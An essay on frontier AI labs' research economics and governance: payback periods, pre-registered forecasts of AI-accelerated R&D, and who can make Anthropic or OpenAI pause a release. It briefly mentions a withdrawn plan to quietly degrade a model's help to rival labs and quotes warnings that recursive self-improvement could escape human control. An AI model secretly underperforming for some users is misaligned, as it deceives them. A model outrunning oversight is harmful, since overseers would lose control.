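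A lab that sells its best model can speed up its rivals' research. In June Anthropic announced safeguards that would quietly make Claude Fable 5 less effective when customers asked for help developing frontier language models. It expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers were outraged, and Anthropic withdrew the policy.

All this suggests a lab can charge extra for a new ability for roughly 6 to 12 months. The estimate is rough because hacking is only one ability, and a model can match another on benchmarks but be less reliable in real work.

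### Months to recover the cost

Suppose a lab spends $3 billion on research compute to produce a new model. Anthropic would have spent about that much in the third quarter of 2026 if its gross margin was 60%. If customers pay $1 billion a month for the model, the lab earns $600 million a month in gross profit at a 60% margin.

Only part of that is a return on the research. Without the new model, the lab would have kept selling the old one and might have earned $300 million a month, even after losing some customers to rivals. In that case, the research added $300 million a month, enough to recover the $3 billion in ten months.

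The extra profit will probably shrink as rivals catch up. If it starts at π a month and falls by a fraction d each month, the total after n months is

π × [1 − (1 − d)^n] / d.

However long the lab waits, this can never exceed π/d.

| What the lab counts | Cost | Gross profit in the first month | Months to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run only, all sales | $0.3 billion | $600 million | 0.5 |
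| All the research, all sales | $3 billion | $600 million | 5 |
| All the research, extra profit only | $3 billion | $300 million | 10 |
| The same, with profit falling 5% a month | $3 billion | $300 million | 14 |
| The same, with profit falling 10% a month | $3 billion | $300 million | Never |

The top row assumes the final run took 10% of the research compute, close to the share Denain and Wu found at OpenAI. A lab that counted costs this way could announce that its model had paid for itself in two weeks, although the investment might never break even.

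The length of the lead matters just as much. If the extra profit stays at $300 million a month but stops after six months, the lab recovers $1.8 billion, for a net loss of $1.2 billion. If it lasts 12 months, the lab has a net gain of $600 million. Current evidence about leads can't rule out either result.

The example leaves out researchers' salaries, which would lengthen the payback period, and lessons that will improve later models, which would shorten it. A board can partly account for those lessons by comparing all research spending over two or three years with the extra gross profit from all the resulting models. It should also look at cash, because a lab that recovers $3 billion from one model may still need investors if the next costs $9 billion.

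### Writing the forecast first

After the money is gone, a lab can nearly always find some number that has improved. A forecast prevents this if it names the measure, the comparison period, the date, the judge and the probability before the lab spends anything. It should also state what the lab will do if the result is disappointing. For example, Anthropic's board could write:

> We think there is a 60% chance that by September 30, 2027, METR will estimate that AECI rose at least 2.5 times as fast over the previous 12 months as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. If the estimate is below 1.5 times, we will not renew our short-term compute deals.

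The board can score the forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not, and lower is better. One score means little, but the average over 20 forecasts would show whether the lab's planners do better than someone who always says 50%, who would score 0.25.

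Even a rough forecast can be informative. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central estimate of 2 counts against that forecast, but METR's plausible range still includes 1.3.

Anthropic set its threshold of doubled progress in advance, but people still disagree about whether the company has crossed it, because a doubling is in the middle of METR's confidence interval. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

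A forecaster should decide beforehand how to treat such an interval, based on what the forecast is for. Investors deciding whether research has paid off might wait until the bottom of the interval passes the target, while someone watching for danger should act when the top passes it. The forecast should also name a replacement test, because Anthropic's current benchmarks are nearly saturated. Once models answer nearly every question correctly, scores can hardly rise even if the models keep improving.

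### When the measures disagree

In Anthropic's third quarter, METR thought the company was improving its models twice as fast as before, but its revenue growth slowed and its models lost ground to OpenAI's. These measures can diverge because METR compared Anthropic with its own past, while customers compared Claude with other models they could buy that month.

Revenue can also rise much faster than capability. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. It grew that much because more businesses learned to use Anthropic's models and existing customers gave them more work, not because the models became 14 times as capable.

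Growth figures for the whole industry need similar care. Todd found that the combined revenue of frontier labs, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold early in 2026. Adding together two companies that grow at different, steady rates could produce this acceleration. If one lab earns $8 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns $2 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue rises 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second.

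Benchmarks and everyday use can diverge as well, as Naam's comparison of METR's time horizons with AI use inside OpenAI showed.

The most important measure depends on what the lab promised. If it justified its budget by promising recursive self-improvement, research speed should keep rising without a matching increase in compute growth. If revenue grows but research speed does not, the lab may have a good business, but its leaders should stop using AGI to defend the research budget. If research speeds up for several years without adding to gross profit or the lab's lead, customers and rivals are getting most of the benefit.

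### A gain for the lab can be a loss for everyone

Success at speeding up research could also be dangerous. Anthropic says that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control of AI. Chan and Huamani quote Amodei's warning that it "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems".

Faster capability research leaves less time for safety work. Suppose a lab needs 18 months to develop safeguards for its next generation of models, which it expects in 24 months. If capability research doubles in speed, those models arrive in 12 months, six months before the safeguards are ready. The safeguards would still be ready in time if AI sped up safety research just as much, but outsiders can't judge whether it does without the kind of compute figures that Anthropic withheld.

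An investment can also pay off for shareholders while making the world worse off on average. Suppose faster research adds $500 billion to a lab's value but raises the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point. The $100 trillion figure is a low estimate for a disaster that might kill everyone, since the world economy produces more than that in a year. Even so, the expected harm is $1 trillion, twice the lab's gain, and shareholders can lose only what they invested.

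Defenders of the spending can reply that customers, patients and others would share the benefits, which might be worth far more than $500 billion. They can also argue that a rival would create the same danger anyway. Both could be right in a particular case, but the lab would have to estimate the public benefits as well as the added risk. The argument about rivals is also weaker for a lab that is ahead, since its own progress may determine how fast its rivals move.

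## Checking who can hold a lab to its long-term aims

If a lab can profit from research that makes everyone else worse off, it matters who can make the lab give up the profit. A lab's leaders may say that they put their mission first, but that means little unless someone can enforce it when it costs money. An assessor can start with four questions:

- Who appoints and removes the directors?
- Who can change the rules?
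- Who gains if the lab earns more?
- What has the lab refused in the past, and what did refusing cost?

### Anthropic: a trust and seven founders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

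This duty is weak by itself. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, directors satisfy it if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. Members of the public can't sue to enforce it. Shareholders of a listed company can sue if they own $2 million of its stock, but few would object to high earnings.

Anthropic therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for people with no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it also gave its seven co-founders joint control of a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters.

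| Decision at Anthropic | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Electing four of the seven directors | The trust, with further approvals for one seat |
| Electing the other three | The co-founders |
| Most other shareholder votes | The co-founders, or public shareholders if most founders can't agree |
| Judging whether a model's risks are acceptable | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
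| Going ahead mainly because rivals pose similar risks anyway | The same two people, if the board and the trust both approve |

The rules on voting come from *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and the rules on risk come from *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026).

The trust can choose a majority of the board, but it has not always done so. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October, one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Dario Amodei, who could break ties as chief executive, could therefore have decided any vote that split the two groups, although the trust could have prevented this by filling the seat.

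Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust is safe from outside investors but not from the people it supervises. It will become more powerful as founders leave, because their special share disappears once fewer than three of them have held it for 90 days.

The trustees' expertise also matters. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the trust, describes it as bringing together experts in AI and ethics. By October 2026 the four trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They may be good at spotting a conflict of interest, but they would probably need someone else to tell them whether a model was safe.

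Outsiders can do little if the trust fails. Anthropic did not disclose the trust's terms until it filed the S-1. A few days earlier, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) noted that they were still undisclosed. Sharma reports that outside shareholders can enforce the trust agreement only if they hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and throughout the lawsuit. At Anthropic's valuation, that would take tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the agreement, but one of them might be the party breaking it.

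Anthropic tells investors in the S-1 that it may delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use, any of which could reduce its revenue. It also says its success depends on having the best models, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, quotes its admission that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote on either risk.

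### Who gains at Anthropic

Each co-founder owns about 240 million of Anthropic's roughly 17 billion shares, or 1.4% of the company, and has pledged to give away 80% of that. After that, the seven co-founders would together own about 2% and still control most votes. At Anthropic's pre-listing valuation of $965 billion, each would keep shares worth about $2.7 billion. The pledge therefore weakens the founders' financial reason to hurry but does not remove it.

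Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a fund for public benefit. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund could do a lot of good, but Anthropic owns it, so it is not an independent check. The fund also grows as the company's value rises, so it gives nobody a reason to slow down.

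### OpenAI: a nonprofit in charge of a business

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The charter suggests this might apply once the other project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

If labs kept promises to stop competing with a safe enough rival that was close to AGI, they would have much less reason to race. OpenAI's charter makes this promise, but OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies, and the charter gives no outsider the power to overrule it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded partly over concerns about safety, is an obvious candidate, and the two companies are still competing.

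The nonprofit's directors used their greatest power on November 17, 2023, when they fired Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many of those employees also owned shares they expected to sell soon at a high price. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had fired him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

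An independent review attributed OpenAI's board crisis to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns, so the crisis did not test whether OpenAI would put safety ahead of revenue. It showed that a board can have a clear legal right to remove a chief executive but be unable to do so if staff refuse to accept the decision. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could face the same problem, since the company's employees also own shares.

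In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove every director. An agreement with California's attorney general also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's arrangement is less clear. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus that such decisions go to the board.

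The committee may still find it hard to say no. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, said that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce this problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation in September 2026 with no vote on the company's board. However, Altman or someone he designates first decides whether a model is safe to release, so at both labs the initial decision falls to a chief executive who is also responsible for revenue.

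### The contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI's early agreements with Microsoft excluded AGI from Microsoft's license, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had built it. In principle, this let the nonprofit withhold AGI from OpenAI's largest investor. But it also gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft a reason to deny that OpenAI had built it. The Information reported in 2024 that the companies had agreed to define AGI as AI that could generate about $100 billion in profits.

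In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They also extended Microsoft's license through 2032 and expanded it to cover models built after AGI. According to the terms Willison reproduces, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

The companies changed the deal again in April 2026. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that OpenAI now owes Microsoft a capped share of its revenue through 2030, however capable its technology becomes. OpenAI can no longer escape those payments by declaring AGI, which removes one reason to exaggerate its progress. But the nonprofit has lost a power that investors could not easily have taken without its consent.

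### Musk's attempt to enforce the mission

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and later sued, accusing its leaders of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. He wanted Altman and Greg Brockman to lose their jobs, the for-profit company to be broken up, and up to $150 billion to go to the foundation, according to Ruwitch (2026). In May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

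Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI's founders had broken their promises. The verdict therefore doesn't vindicate OpenAI's conduct, but it suggests that donors are unreliable enforcers. Musk sued four years after his last contribution, when he was already running a competitor. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have more power to protect the nonprofit's mission, if they choose to use it.

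### Labs inside larger companies

Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI have no independent body like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation. Google's founders control most of the votes at Alphabet, Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, and Musk controls SpaceX. DeepMind spent years asking Google for a separate legal structure that would have given it more independence, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had refused. These labs can keep their long-term aims only while the people who control their parent companies share them.

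### What labs have given up

Anthropic's dispute with the US military is the clearest case of a lab risking revenue for a principle. The company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk.

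Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company warns in the S-1 that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or avoid its products.

The refusal hurt Anthropic less than it might have, because its annualized revenue more than tripled early in the year. The refusal also concerned how a customer would use AI, not whether Anthropic would build a more capable model. Within a day, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department, though it said the agreement restricted the same two uses.

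Anthropic also stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies in 2025 and estimated the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. The decision was consistent with its stated concern about authoritarian governments, but it also kept its best models away from some competitors.

Labs have also delayed releases, as Anthropic did with the first Claude and OpenAI with Astra. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint, because the company probably lost much of the consumer market by waiting, and it had no guarantee that it could catch up later.

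### Commitments that gave way

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone if competitors kept going.

Under Anthropic's current policy, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other developers already create much of the same risk. Requiring two approvals is better than leaving the decision to management. But a lab is most likely to need a promise to pause when rivals are close behind, which is also when this argument for going ahead is easiest to make.

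OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. It said it might relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first check that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would announce the change. OpenAI had already failed to give its superintelligence safety team the compute it had promised. Google removed its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025, citing global competition for leadership in AI.

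A lab can defend any of these changes by arguing that restraint by one company achieves little. That is sometimes true, but an assessor should then give no credit for promises that apply only if rivals make them too. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's support for pacing is mostly conditional in this way, because it will accept embedded evaluators on its own but wants the other measures to apply across the industry. The record supports Mowshowitz's judgments in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that the company has taken bold stands despite substantial downsides and that some of its conduct is "deeply disappointing".

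### Whether founders are better guardians than shareholders

NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that critics worry public shareholders will make Anthropic put short-term revenue first. Amodei answered at the listing that an obsession with safety had been in the company's "DNA from the start". Some investors may already value the company less because of its public duties, according to Axios. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models.

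Founder control is meant to protect a company from this pressure. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that Meta and Snap have similar arrangements. Defenders can cite figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, which Lichtenberg reports. Since 1980, newly listed technology companies with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while single-class companies have trailed by 2.4 points. But investors are more willing to accept weak voting rights in the most promising companies, so founder control may not have caused the difference. Good returns also don't show that founders protected anyone besides shareholders.

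Almost nobody can remove founders who control their company, even if they make a terrible decision. Anthropic's trust can replace a majority of the board, which Meta's shareholders cannot do. But the founders helped choose the first trustees, and Frazier called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

The timing of the broken promises suggests that both sides overestimate the influence of public shareholders. Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause nine months before it had public shareholders, and OpenAI relaxed its policy as a private company. Competition was enough to make both labs back down, so keeping shareholders out of the decision protects a lab's mission only if its founders are willing to fall behind competitors.

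Investors can also apply pressure without votes, because a falling share price reduces employees' wealth and makes it more expensive to raise money. Suppliers can apply pressure more directly. For example, Google can tie $30 billion of Anthropic's funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

### Testing the power to say no

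Sharma suggests that boards decide before a launch who can pause it, how the company would pay for the delay, and what happens to managers who ignore the rules. If someone overrides a pause, the company would record who did it and why before the release. Sharma also suggests that the finance chief calculate the cost of a 90-day delay.

Suppose a new Anthropic model would add $300 million a month to gross profit. A 90-day delay would cost about $900 million, less than 1% of the cash and short-term investments the company had in September. But if the delay made Anthropic miss a revenue target and Google withheld the whole $30 billion, the lost funding would be 33 times the lost profit. A director who wants to know whether the company can afford to delay a model should therefore read its financing contracts as well as its safety policy.
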